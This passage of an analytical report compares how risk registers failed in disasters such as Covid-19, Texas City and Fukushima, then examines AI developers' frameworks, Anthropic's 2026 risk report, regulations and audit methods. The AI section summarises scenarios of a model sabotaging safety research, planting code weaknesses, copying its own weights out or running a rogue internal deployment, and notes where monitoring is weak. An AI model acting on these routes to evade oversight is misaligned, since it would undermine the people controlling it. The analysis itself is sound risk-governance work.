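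These flaws do not correspond one-to-one with the three types. The first helps explain both the missing scenario and the figure of 200 deaths, and the fifth is about mitigation. The third suggests that even the flu entry was partly Underscored. The entry allowed for 820,000 deaths, but the assessments left out the cost of preventing them. A government board noted in 2022 that lockdown was partly why the economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020.

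Hallett considered a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic foreseeable, because two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused outbreaks within the previous twenty years. She therefore rejected the claim, made to the Inquiry by several witnesses and departments, that Covid-19 had been a black swan. She did accept that no government can foresee everything, and that experts throughout the Western world had ranked flu as the greatest threat of its kind.

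The health department drew a different lesson from SARS and MERS, and its planners expected the next coronavirus to need isolation wards and contact tracing for a small number of patients. The department's most senior official, Wormald (2023), points out in *Sixth Witness Statement of Sir Christopher Stephen Wormald* that SARS killed about 10% of the people who caught it and MERS about 35%, but that both caused regional outbreaks that health services could contain. People without symptoms rarely seemed to pass either disease on. The planners' expectation was a sensible central guess, but two outbreaks are very little evidence about how bad a third could be, and the expert committee had declined to quantify that.

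Wormald also argues that planning for flu did not lead the department to underestimate a pandemic, because the flu scenario had more deaths and hospital admissions than Covid-19 caused. The comparison is not quite fair, because the scenario assumed no countermeasures, while the deaths from Covid-19 occurred despite lockdowns and, later, vaccines. He may still be right about the overall scale, in which case the flu entry's severity was high enough to justify a lot of spending.

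A scenario can estimate the right death toll and still lead to the wrong preparations. Hammond identifies two main differences between the flu scenario and Covid-19: Britain had stockpiled drugs known to work against flu, and Covid-19 spread somewhat faster, sometimes from people without symptoms. She says planners might have paid more attention to measures such as lockdowns if the scenario had been closer to Covid-19.

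Hammond says the secretariat used only one pandemic scenario because it "did not realistically have the capacity" to prepare for several. It therefore chose the one that scientists considered most likely and relied on flexible plans. Limited capacity is a good reason for not having a full plan for every conceivable disease, but a less convincing one for not varying the scenario it had. Officials could have asked what would change if no treatment were available, or if people without symptoms spread the disease. Hammond herself says the first question might have led to more work on developing treatments quickly, and the second to planning for lockdowns. The 2016 and 2019 assessments did contain some variations, which Hallett describes as very limited.

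If the secretariat was too small to consider a second kind of pandemic, the gap in the list resulted from a funding decision. This makes it harder to separate Absent from Unmitigated, because an organisation can fail to fund the work of finding hazards as well as reducing them.

The 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios. In its reply to Hallett, the government agreed that planning "should not be based in isolation on a single reasonable worst-case scenario", according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. By July 2025 it had set up groups of outside experts to challenge the assumptions behind each risk, and planned to start reviewing later that year how to make additional scenarios more prominent (UK Government, 2025 progress report).

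### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that included a tall distillation tower. For several hours they pumped flammable liquid into the tower while none flowed out of the bottom. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they did not notice the level rising because the gauge showed it falling, the high-level alarm did not go off, and the sight glass was too dirty to read.

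The tower overflowed through its relief valves into a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting emergency releases, and from there out of a stack open to the air. An idling vehicle probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead had been in or around temporary trailers, which BP had put near the unit mainly for convenience.

A refinery health and safety plan dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, contained a warning that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". A likely death scores high enough to require action on almost any scale, so the explosion was Unmitigated, judged by this plan.

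Anyone who knew how often people died at the site could have given the same warning without knowing about the tower. Twenty-three people had died at the site in the previous 30 years, an average of 1.15 every 18 months. If the deaths had been independent, the chance of at least one in any 18 months would have been 1 − e^(−1.15), or about 68%. The true chance was lower because some accidents killed several people, but three workers had died in 2004 alone. The plan's list of weaknesses was more informative because it included the condition of equipment, the inspection of safety-critical instruments and the competence of operators, and the Board found that all of these contributed to the explosion.

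More detailed documents lead to different classifications. In 2003 BP studied accident risks across the site and listed the top 80. The list included neither the unit that exploded nor any blowdown drum, so the hazard was Absent based on that document. Engineers also analysed the unit's hazards in 1993 and updated the analysis in 1998 and 2003. The 1993 version mentioned the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, but no version included the possibility that an overfilled tower could send liquid into the drum.

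A separate safety review of the relief system did consider overfilling, but concluded that it was not credible because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. This is a clear case of Underscored, because the reviewers assumed that these instruments would work. Nobody had listed them as critical equipment, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of any work on the gauge in the five years before the explosion.

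The refinery's own records contradicted the review. Operators had overfilled another tower in the same unit in 1994. In more than three-quarters of this tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. An engineer who had looked at those start-ups could hardly have dismissed overfilling as not credible. BP had also planned a new review of the unit's relief valves, due on 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

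### What BP's auditors had found, and what BP had cut

BP's managers had plenty of general warnings. A 2002 study, which they shared with executives in London, reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" after more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in two years.

An audit in September 2003 found the refinery's infrastructure and equipment in poor condition. It criticised a "checkbook mentality", in which managers spent the money they had instead of asking for enough to deal with known risks. It also found that safety actions could stay overdue without anyone intervening.

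In March 2004 BP's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 audits from the previous year, including the one that covered Texas City. They reported that risk assessment across the company was "often incomplete" and that business units did not understand or address major hazards. The head of refining and marketing responded by telling managers to concentrate on vehicle safety and controlling hazardous jobs, neither of which would have stopped a tower from overflowing.

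In the same month, process safety specialists from other BP sites audited the refinery. They found that it had no engineering documents for many of its relief valves, which people there had known for about ten years, and that 20% of open safety actions were overdue. The auditors had a week, relied on samples and looked mostly at management systems. They reported no findings that named the unit that exploded a year later. They had therefore discovered that the refinery was not fixing known problems without discovering that the tower could overflow into the drum.

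Cuts after BP's merger with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, reduced spending on safe operation and legal compliance by $33 million, or 45%, between 1998 and 1999. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005. The refinery's leader argued that this was too deep and won back less than half of the money. Total maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went toward dealing with breakdowns.

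Over the previous 15 years, managers had also rejected several proposals to remove open stacks like this one. The usual alternative is a flare, which burns vapour before it can form a cloud. In 2002 the refinery was building a flare for a neighbouring unit, and its engineers asked whether to make the pipe large enough to serve both units. Managers chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000.

No one seems to have viewed that choice as trading lives for $150,000. Most of the proposals were about pollution rules, and managers judged them by what those rules required. Nobody had listed an overflow from the tower as a risk, so managers could save the money without having to accept that risk.

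### Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers used a government research body's forecast of where large earthquakes might happen to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. That July, executives decided to ask Japan's society of civil engineers to study the question before building anything. On 11 March 2011, before the study was finished, a tsunami of about 14 or 15 metres flooded the plant and most of its emergency generators, many of which were in basements. Three reactors melted down.

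The tsunami was Underscored if the score is the height that TEPCO officially used, and Unmitigated if it is the 2008 estimate. The executives argued that the forecast was too uncertain to act on, and seismologists did disagree about it. This was a fair reason not to start on a sea wall immediately, but a weaker one for leaving the generators unprotected for more than two and a half years, because watertight doors or a few generators on higher ground would have cost far less. An organisation accepts the existing risk while it studies a hazard, and someone should record that decision too.

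### Rules for choosing a type

In each of these cases, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the type, because they are looking at different documents, different dates, or hazards described in more or less detail. A type belongs to a particular hazard in a particular register, so a disaster has a type only after somebody has decided which register and which hazard to use. Five rules make those decisions explicit.

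A disaster's type should depend on the register given to the people who could have paid for the mitigation. The choice of register can change the classification even within one country. The Welsh government's 2019 corporate register mentioned only a "disruption event", with nothing specific about pandemics. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018–19 register that health services might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning, and Hallett heard that the department lacked the resources to do enough about this. The pandemic was therefore arguably Absent from the Welsh register and Unmitigated in the Northern Irish one. If two organisations could each have reduced the harm, as National Grid and Heathrow could, each needs its own row.

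**2. We use the register as it stood on the day of the disaster, and judge its scores by the evidence available by then.** The ash cloud counts as Absent only because officials had deleted its entry a year before. An entry can also be too new for anyone to have acted on it. BP could not have repaired a refinery in the eight days between its plan and the explosion, but executives had received much the same warning from the 2002 study, so the short gap does not change the disaster's type.

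**3. An entry must match the hazard, but not the exact scenario.** An entry covers a disaster if the mitigations under it could have reduced the harm. If several entries meet this test, the one that describes the event most closely applies. A hazard is Underscored when the register lists it but considers only a mild scenario.

Two British entries covered Covid-19. The flu entry had led to a draft law and plans for temporary mortuaries, both of which proved useful. The entry for other new diseases relied on contact tracing, which was the right kind of measure on far too small a scale. The case is classed as Underscored because Covid-19 is not flu and the second entry is the closer match. Hallett called the absence of a scenario a "fundamental error", and it counts as a scoring mistake under this rule.

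This rule could reward vagueness, since a register with the single entry "accidents" might seem to cover everything. Such an entry would usually fail because it is hard to attach a useful mitigation to it, but some cases will remain borderline.

**4. The first step that failed in that register decides the type.** At Texas City, the people who could have paid were the refinery's leaders and BP's refining executives, who decided budgets for the whole site. The closest thing to a register at that level is the site's health and safety plan. In February 2005, managers also showed two of BP's vice-presidents the poor state of the refinery and the effect of the cuts. The plan's entry covers the explosion, because working instruments would have warned the operators. It listed the danger of a death and called it likely, so the first failure came after listing and scoring, and the case is Unmitigated.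 The plan predicted the death of "someone", not 15 people, so a strict reader could call the case Underscored, but a higher severity score would hardly have made the warning clearer.

**5. Each classification should list the other types the case could have been, and what would have to change for each to apply.** An engineer who wants to prevent another overflow will learn more from the relief-system review than from the site's plan, although under rule 1 the plan determines the type. Recording the alternatives keeps that information and lets readers who disagree with a rule see which cases would be classified differently without it.

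### The cases under these rules

| Disaster | Register | Type | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSE in Britain | Expert advice to government on the danger to people | Underscored | Absent at the start of the epidemic; Unmitigated if the poorly enforced offal ban counts as the first failure |
| Home Insulation Program | The program's risk register | Absent (Removed) | Underscored if the register is Hoitink's earlier risk plan |
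| Francis Scott Key Bridge | The bridge owner's list of hazards, assumed to omit ship collisions | Absent (Out of scope) | Underscored if the owner had listed collisions without calculating the risk |
| 2010 ash cloud | National Risk Assessment | Absent (Removed) | Listed, with an unknown score, before the 2009 deletion |
| Macondo well | The well team's register | Underscored | Absent if a blowout needs its own entry; Unmitigated if the register is BP's company-level assessment |
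| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing's functional hazard assessment | Underscored | Unmitigated if the pilots' response counts as a safeguard that failed |
| Hurricane Katrina | FEMA's ranking and the Hurricane Pam scenario | Unmitigated | Underscored if the hazard is a levee breach, which the Pam scenario left out |
| Attack on Ireland's health service | The HSE's corporate register | Unmitigated | Underscored if a severity of 4 was too low |
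| North Hyde fire | National Grid's corporate register and asset risks | Unmitigated | Absent if the substation needs its own entry; Underscored if the register is the transformer's condition score |
| Heathrow's closure | Heathrow's register | Unmitigated (accepted, without a full record) | Underscored if managers overestimated how reliable the supply was |
| Covid-19 in Britain | National Security Risk Assessment, 2019 | Underscored | Absent if a non-flu pandemic needs its own entry; Unmitigated if the flu entry is the closest |
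| Texas City refinery | The site's health and safety plan | Unmitigated | Absent from the 2003 list of 80 risks; Underscored in the relief-system review |
| Fukushima Daiichi | TEPCO's official tsunami height | Underscored | Unmitigated if the 2008 estimate counts as the score |

Every case could fit at least one other type. In seven of the thirteen, choosing a different register or level of detail is enough to change the type. Some alternatives are more plausible than others. Few people would classify the attack on Ireland's health service as anything but Unmitigated, while the classification of Covid-19 is a close call.

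The table leaves out September 11 because neither Bazerman nor IRGC identifies a register that listed or omitted the threat. The other cases were chosen because investigators documented them well, so the table cannot show how common each type is. It may well include too many Unmitigated cases, since an organisation that records a hazard and then neglects it leaves investigators more evidence than one that never thought of it.

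## What serves as a risk register at an AI developer

An investigator who wanted to classify a future disaster at an AI developer would first have to find the register that its executives were using. The developer may well keep one, but outsiders mostly see other documents. Four kinds of document contain some of a register's columns:

- Safety framework. This published policy covers which catastrophic risks the developer tracks, how capable a model must become before it needs stronger safeguards, and what those safeguards will be. It applies to future models as well as current ones, so it resembles the hospital's rules for keeping a register more than the register itself.
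- Risk report. Here the developer assesses how much risk its models pose at a particular date, with the safeguards then in place. It draws on system cards, which developers publish with new models to report test results.
- Internal register. Only staff, and perhaps auditors, can read it.
- Filing to a regulator. Recent laws require some developers to send the authorities risk assessments or summaries of them, which the public may never see.

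A reader may need several of these documents to reconstruct one row of a risk register. If the hazard is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, for example, the framework names it, a system card gives the model's scores on virology tests, and the risk report rates the danger. The risk's owner, if the developer has published one, is probably listed in the framework's governance section.

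### An invented register for an AI developer

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give an example of an internal register. They invented it to show how a company's own auditors might decide what to examine first, so the ratings do not describe any real developer:

| Risk | Rating | Trend | Last assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
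| Outsiders use a model's hacking abilities for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Late 2025 |
| A state steals a model's weights and can use it without restrictions | 15 | Steady | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Staff misuse an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date |
| Tests fail to reveal that a model has a dangerous ability | 10 | Rising | No date |
| A model helps someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 15 | Rising | No date |

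A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The ratings reflect likelihood and impact, but the register doesn't show the two separately. If each rating is the product of two numbers from 1 to 5, every 15 combines a 3 and a 5. For a "catastrophic" cyberattack, the 5 is probably the impact. The 8 for staff misuse is harder to interpret, since it could mean a likely problem with minor effects or an unlikely one with serious effects.

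The entry about tests is unusual because the other ratings depend on it. If the tests miss a model's ability to help with weapons, the score for the weapons entry will probably be too low as well. But the tests entry's score of 10 is below the hospital board's threshold of 12, so a developer with the same rule would not pay for better tests.

The register has no columns for mitigations or owners. In Gomez and colleagues' scheme, auditors work out the mitigations at the next stage by tracing how a cyberattack could happen and where tests, filters, monitoring or an incident team could stop it. To fill in the register, they would need the company's incident history, near misses, test results and security assessments, most of which are private.

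### Anthropic's report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the nearest thing to a published register among the documents discussed here. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in February as the first report under version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and expected to publish another every three to six months. The report covers all the company's models, including those only its staff can use, but concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable. It has four main entries:

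| Threat | Anthropic's rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation using it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | "Very low but not negligible" | No sign of consistent dangerous goals; limited ability to deceive; some monitoring |
| Models automate research so fully that they upset the balance of power or escape control | "Very low" | The model cannot yet do all the work |
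| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" | Filters and other safeguards on the more capable models |
| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | The model is not yet capable enough to help them |

These are ratings of residual risk, and Anthropic gives no equivalent set of ratings without safeguards. It does say that, without safeguards, the threat from known weapons would be "very significant" in one scenario, where someone gets months of help through a publicly known jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals).

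The summary gives no probabilities for its ratings, which makes them hard to use for deciding how much to spend on safeguards. Suppose a catastrophe would kill ten million people. At a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and at 1 in a million it is 10. Many people would call both chances "very low", although the higher one could justify spending a hundred times as much. The omission is understandable because nobody has good data on events that have never happened. Anthropic admits that its staff have not agreed on a likelihood for automated research.

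The sabotage entry is the most detailed, with eight scenarios. For example, a model might do poor work on safety research, hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or copy its own weights to an outside server. For each scenario, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the misbehavior would be, then rates the mitigating factors as strong, moderate or weak. It rates monitoring as weak in three of the eight. For one of those three, a "persistent rogue internal deployment", the only other mitigating factor in its table is that the model is probably not disposed to try, which it rates as moderate.

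A reader can also check some of the evidence. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of AI research tests, above the 0.6 threshold past which Anthropic had decided the tests could no longer rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its technical staff, none of whom thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, and kept the rating at "very low". The rating may well be right, because replacing one junior researcher is much easier than automating a whole field, but it now rested more heavily on employees' opinions.

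Some of the evidence on weapons for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. In a two-day trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with help from Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. A repeat would not have changed the model's safeguards, since Anthropic already applied its stricter set to every model at least as capable as Opus 4.

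### What Anthropic left out of scope

Anthropic argues that studying a few risks closely will produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many. It chose risks that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, that clearly involve AI, and that seem plausible given history. It also favoured risks that would give little warning. It sometimes made rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasoned informally.

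This leaves many hazards outside the report. Anthropic used to group radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones. It explains in a footnote that it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from this analysis because a lack of materials holds back their builders more than a lack of knowledge does, and that it is working on nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy. The report also has no entry for people using Claude in cyberattacks, which Anthropic lists among the risks that other teams study, along with child safety, self-harm and the effects of AI on jobs. Theft of the weights has no entry either, and appears mainly as something that security measures should prevent. Cyberattacks and theft of the weights are two of the three risks that Gomez and colleagues rated 15.

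Anthropic says it uses separate documents to deal with legal requirements that go further than the report. It has also redacted some passages, including a whole section on safeguards against weapons, to protect public safety or its intellectual property.

### SaferAI's comparison of twelve frameworks

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks since promising to do so at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They used 65 criteria, weighted by importance and based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, depending on how fully it committed the company to the practice.

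The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could close much of the gap by adopting commitments that others have already made.

Most frameworks covered two to four broad areas, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. No developer scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk it had not already identified. Amazon and G42 suggested that red teaming might find some, but no developer described a process designed for this. Developers scored slightly better on noticing new risks after a model's release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50% for having an internal process to do so, and Meta scored 75% for planning to add new risks to its assessments.

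Scenarios were also scarce. Meta described some for each catastrophic outcome it listed, and xAI set out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Ziosi and colleagues report that, more generally, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

No developer published probability or severity scores for its scenarios. Cohere had the lowest total but did better than most on this part of a register, because it rated the likelihood and severity of various harms in words, from "low" to "very high". NVIDIA described a repository of potential hazards and a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but did not apply the formula to particular scenarios. Some developers said how much harm would count as severe. xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's was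 thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither said what probability of that harm it would accept.

Only Microsoft explicitly assigned its risks to owners, who were designated senior executives. Descriptions of mitigations varied widely. Amazon spent nearly three pages on its security measures, while xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and gave no details.

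### How far to trust the scores

These scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document. A developer could therefore score badly despite having an excellent private register. It could also score well while breaking its promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. The scores are also a weak measure of quality, because a developer gets credit for setting a threshold even if it is much too high.

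The overall rankings depend heavily on the scorers' judgement and on what they measure. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looked at more than frameworks and gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI also ranked G42 third after helping to write its framework. The findings about specific gaps are more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability.

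Some of the scores are out of date. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, so it did not cover the compliance framework Anthropic published in December 2025 or version 3 of its main policy, from February 2026. Version 3 introduced the risk reports, and a new assessment might credit Anthropic for committing to publish them, but it would not count their contents unless SaferAI changed its method. The 2024 edition did cover all public documents, so comparing its scores with the later ones would not show whether developers had improved.

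### What the law requires developers to record

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice sets out one way to fulfil them. The code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

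The code's safety chapter, which the institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also use research, past incidents, near misses and information from the EU's AI Office to list other systemic risks that their model could pose, then analyse the list and decide which risks are real. When they test a model, they must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. These requirements are much closer to a search for missing hazards than anything SaferAI found in the frameworks.

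For each risk they identify, signatories must develop scenarios and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", so the problem of ratings in words remains under the code. Signatories must also set measurable levels of risk, decide whether the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, and make executives responsible for managing it.

Signatories record the results in a Model Report. The report must describe how they looked for risks and compare the risk with and without safeguards, so a reader could tell an Underscored hazard from an Unmitigated one. The AI Office receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires, but signatories need to publish only summaries for the public, and only "as necessary".

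California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers covered by the law: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The office receives a summary of each assessment, according to the digest of the bill on CalMatters. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must explain how the company identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, which leaves the company a lot of freedom over the method. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch".

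The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine could improve compliance, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write more detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Davis Polk explains that developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, and that the largest will have to follow the frameworks they publish. The largest developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold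 as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original bill, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Both state laws could face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

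### Which failures an outsider can look for

The documents fill in a register's columns as follows:

| Column | The twelve frameworks | Anthropic's Risk Report | Gomez and colleagues' invented register | Model Report under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Mostly two to four broad areas | Four | Five | Four named risks, plus any others identified |
| Scenario | Rare | Eight for sabotage, less detail elsewhere | One line per entry | Required |
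| Likelihood and severity | Almost never rated | Discussed in prose | Merged into one number | Estimate required; words allowed |
| Mitigation | Often general or optional | Described, with redactions | None | Required |
| Owner | Rarely named | Not in the summary | None | In the framework, which the AI Office also receives |
| Residual risk | Not shown to be within limits | Rated in words | Not separate | Compared with the risk without safeguards |
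| Who can read it | Everyone | Everyone, apart from redactions | Staff and auditors, if it were real | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |

Absent hazards are the easiest failure to look for, because developers publish the list of hazards more often than any other part of a register. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for example, are among the four risks named in the EU code but not among Anthropic's four entries. This doesn't show that Anthropic has ignored them, since other documents or teams may cover them, but a reader can ask about them. Comparing lists won't reveal a hazard that no one has thought of. Old versions of a list can also show which hazards have been removed. Anthropic's footnote about nuclear and radiological weapons lets specialists object to their removal, which British earth scientists could not do when officials deleted the hazard that covered volcanic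 ash.

Outsiders can look for Underscored hazards only where a developer publishes its reasoning. They can dispute an assumption behind a "very low" estimate, though they can't show that the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. For example, Anthropic assumes that an amateur building a biological weapon would need a model's help for weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that keep working for that long. It acknowledges that its safeguards would be less reliable if a single session were enough. A biologist could have a useful opinion on how long the amateur would need help without seeing confidential material, just as a pilot could have questioned Boeing's three-second assumption.

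Outsiders learn about Unmitigated hazards mostly from what the developer admits. Anthropic disclosed that its automatic monitors did not cover every internal use of its models and that it had not tested them from end to end. But a reader cannot tell from the report whether the safeguards it describes worked on a given day, or whether a repair was overdue. The warning about the North Hyde transformer was in National Grid's internal records for more than six years. An equivalent warning at an AI developer would probably be in a document that only its staff could read.

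## What an audit can detect of each type of failure

An auditor who can see a developer's records, interview its staff and test its systems can check much more than an outsider who reads its published documents. There is a simple argument that such an auditor will detect Unmitigated hazards best, Underscored hazards partly, and Absent hazards only with a reference list:

1. Auditors detect a failure by comparing the register with something outside it.
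2. The entry for an Unmitigated hazard describes a safeguard that should exist now, so the auditor can go and look at the safeguard.
3. The entry for an Underscored hazard contains an estimate of how likely or how bad an event is. If the event is rare, the auditor has little to compare the estimate with and must examine the reasoning behind it.
4. An Absent hazard has no entry, so the auditor has nothing to check until somebody supplies a list of what the register should contain.

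The first premise is almost a definition of auditing. The other three depend on arithmetic and on how well people find hazards, and each has exceptions.

### Estimating how many hazards two lists have missed

Suppose the hospital's register lists 30 hazards. An auditor lists 20 without seeing the register, and 15 of them are also in it. The auditor has found five hazards that the hospital missed, and can also use the two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither.

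This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, biologists net some, mark them, release them and later net a second batch. If three-quarters of the second batch have marks, the biologists infer that they marked about three-quarters of all the fish. In the hospital's case, the register contains 15 of the auditor's 20 hazards, or 75%. If the auditor's list is a fair sample of all the hazards, the register contains about 75% of them, which gives

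estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40

Together the lists name 30 + 20 − 15 = 35 hazards, so about five are missing from both.

With lists this short, the estimate is imprecise. The estimated number of hazards missing from both lists would be one if 18 hazards had matched instead of 15, and 12 if only 12 had matched. What counts as a match is also a matter of judgement, since one person may write "flood" and another "loss of power in the basement".

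A more serious problem arises if both lists come from the same source. Suppose the hospital faces 60 hazards, and a standard handbook describes 40 of them. The hospital's staff take 30 hazards from the handbook, and the auditor separately takes 20. On average, 15 will match, and the estimated total will again be 40, which is only the number of hazards in the handbook. The estimate implies that five hazards are missing from both lists, but the true number is 25, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

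The estimate is also too low when different people tend to notice the same hazards. It is too high if the auditor deliberately looks for hazards missing from the register, because fewer matches increase the estimated total. The auditor should therefore write their own list before opening the register. If the two lists are likely to share sources, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

A list from a different source can expose the problem. Suppose an insurer's claims records show 12 hazards, spread evenly across the 60 real ones. About six will be among the register's 30, so the estimate becomes 30 × 12 ÷ 6 = 60. A large gap between this estimate and the earlier one would suggest that the hospital and its auditor had been using the same handbook.

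### How many hazards structured methods find

Many organisations use a structured method to draw up their lists of risks. The best known in the chemical industry is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen with no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. Teams can also use failure modes and effects analysis, which Boeing's "major" rating did not require, and apply it to the steps of a process instead of the parts of a machine. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) is a faster, guided form of brainstorming.

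*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two of these methods at a London service for patients taking the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Two groups of five, matched by profession, each held a workshop on the same day with the same facilitators. One group used SWIFT for two hours and listed 61 risks. The other used a healthcare version of failure modes and effects analysis for six hours and listed 72. If a partial match counts as half, each group found only about a third of the other's risks.

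Capture-recapture put the total number of risks at about 190. By that estimate, each group had found between 30% and 40% of them, and about 80 were on neither list. The longer workshop gave 12 risks its highest rating and recommended further analysis of them. The SWIFT group had fully matched none of these 12, and it had no partial match for seven of them, including recording the wrong dose.

Even 190 was probably too low, because both groups worked from the same diagram of the service's tasks, which covered only what the service directly controlled. Earlier incident investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients passed between services, for example between the clinic and their family doctor, and both groups largely missed these. Neither mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the service took blood samples. One group asked whether patients understood their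 treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the procedure.

This was a small study of one service, and none of the participants had used these methods before. More experienced teams with more time might have found more of the same risks. But Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which two teams applied failure modes and effects analysis to the same process and had only a few risks in common.

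The evidence on HAZOP is less direct. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) argues that neither HAZOP nor failure modes and effects analysis can answer what he calls the completeness question, which is whether you have thought of everything and, if so, how you know. He was introducing an alternative method, so he had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the older ones, but the clinic's results support his argument.

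However, incomplete lists may not cause most accidents. *Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, a conference abstract from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, cites a US offshore regulator's data on 1,443 incidents. Problems with hazard identification contributed to 13% of them. The true share could be higher, since investigators may not notice what a list lacked. But if it is close to 13%, auditors who can check only scores and safeguards could still prevent many accidents.

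An auditor of an AI developer can choose from a growing number of published taxonomies of risks and harms, which Ziosi and colleagues survey. They are convenient, but the developer's staff have probably read them too, so an auditor who uses only these is in the same position as the auditor with the handbook. Incident reports, records of near misses and interviews with people outside the safety team are more likely to add something new.

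### What ten quiet years show about a score

Suppose the hospital does list the flood but gives it a yearly likelihood of 1 in 1,000, and the auditor suspects that 1 in 50 is closer. The hospital points out that it has not flooded in ten years. If its estimate is right, the probability of ten years without a flood is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.99. If the auditor is right, it is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82. Ten years without a flood are likely under either estimate, even though one is twenty times the other. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should now favour the hospital's by only about 55 to 45. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 156 years without a flood.

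A single flood would be much stronger evidence, because at least one flood in ten years is about 18 times as likely under the auditor's estimate. A record can therefore show that a low likelihood is wrong much more easily than that it is right.

Pooling records from many organisations helps. Over ten years, 100 similar hospitals would together have about one flood at the lower rate and 20 at the higher. But the hospitals must resemble this one and not all be on the same river, where one storm could flood them together. AI developers have much less to pool because there are few of them. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major new models appear roughly every 110 days, so a good safety record often belongs to a model that the developer is about to replace.

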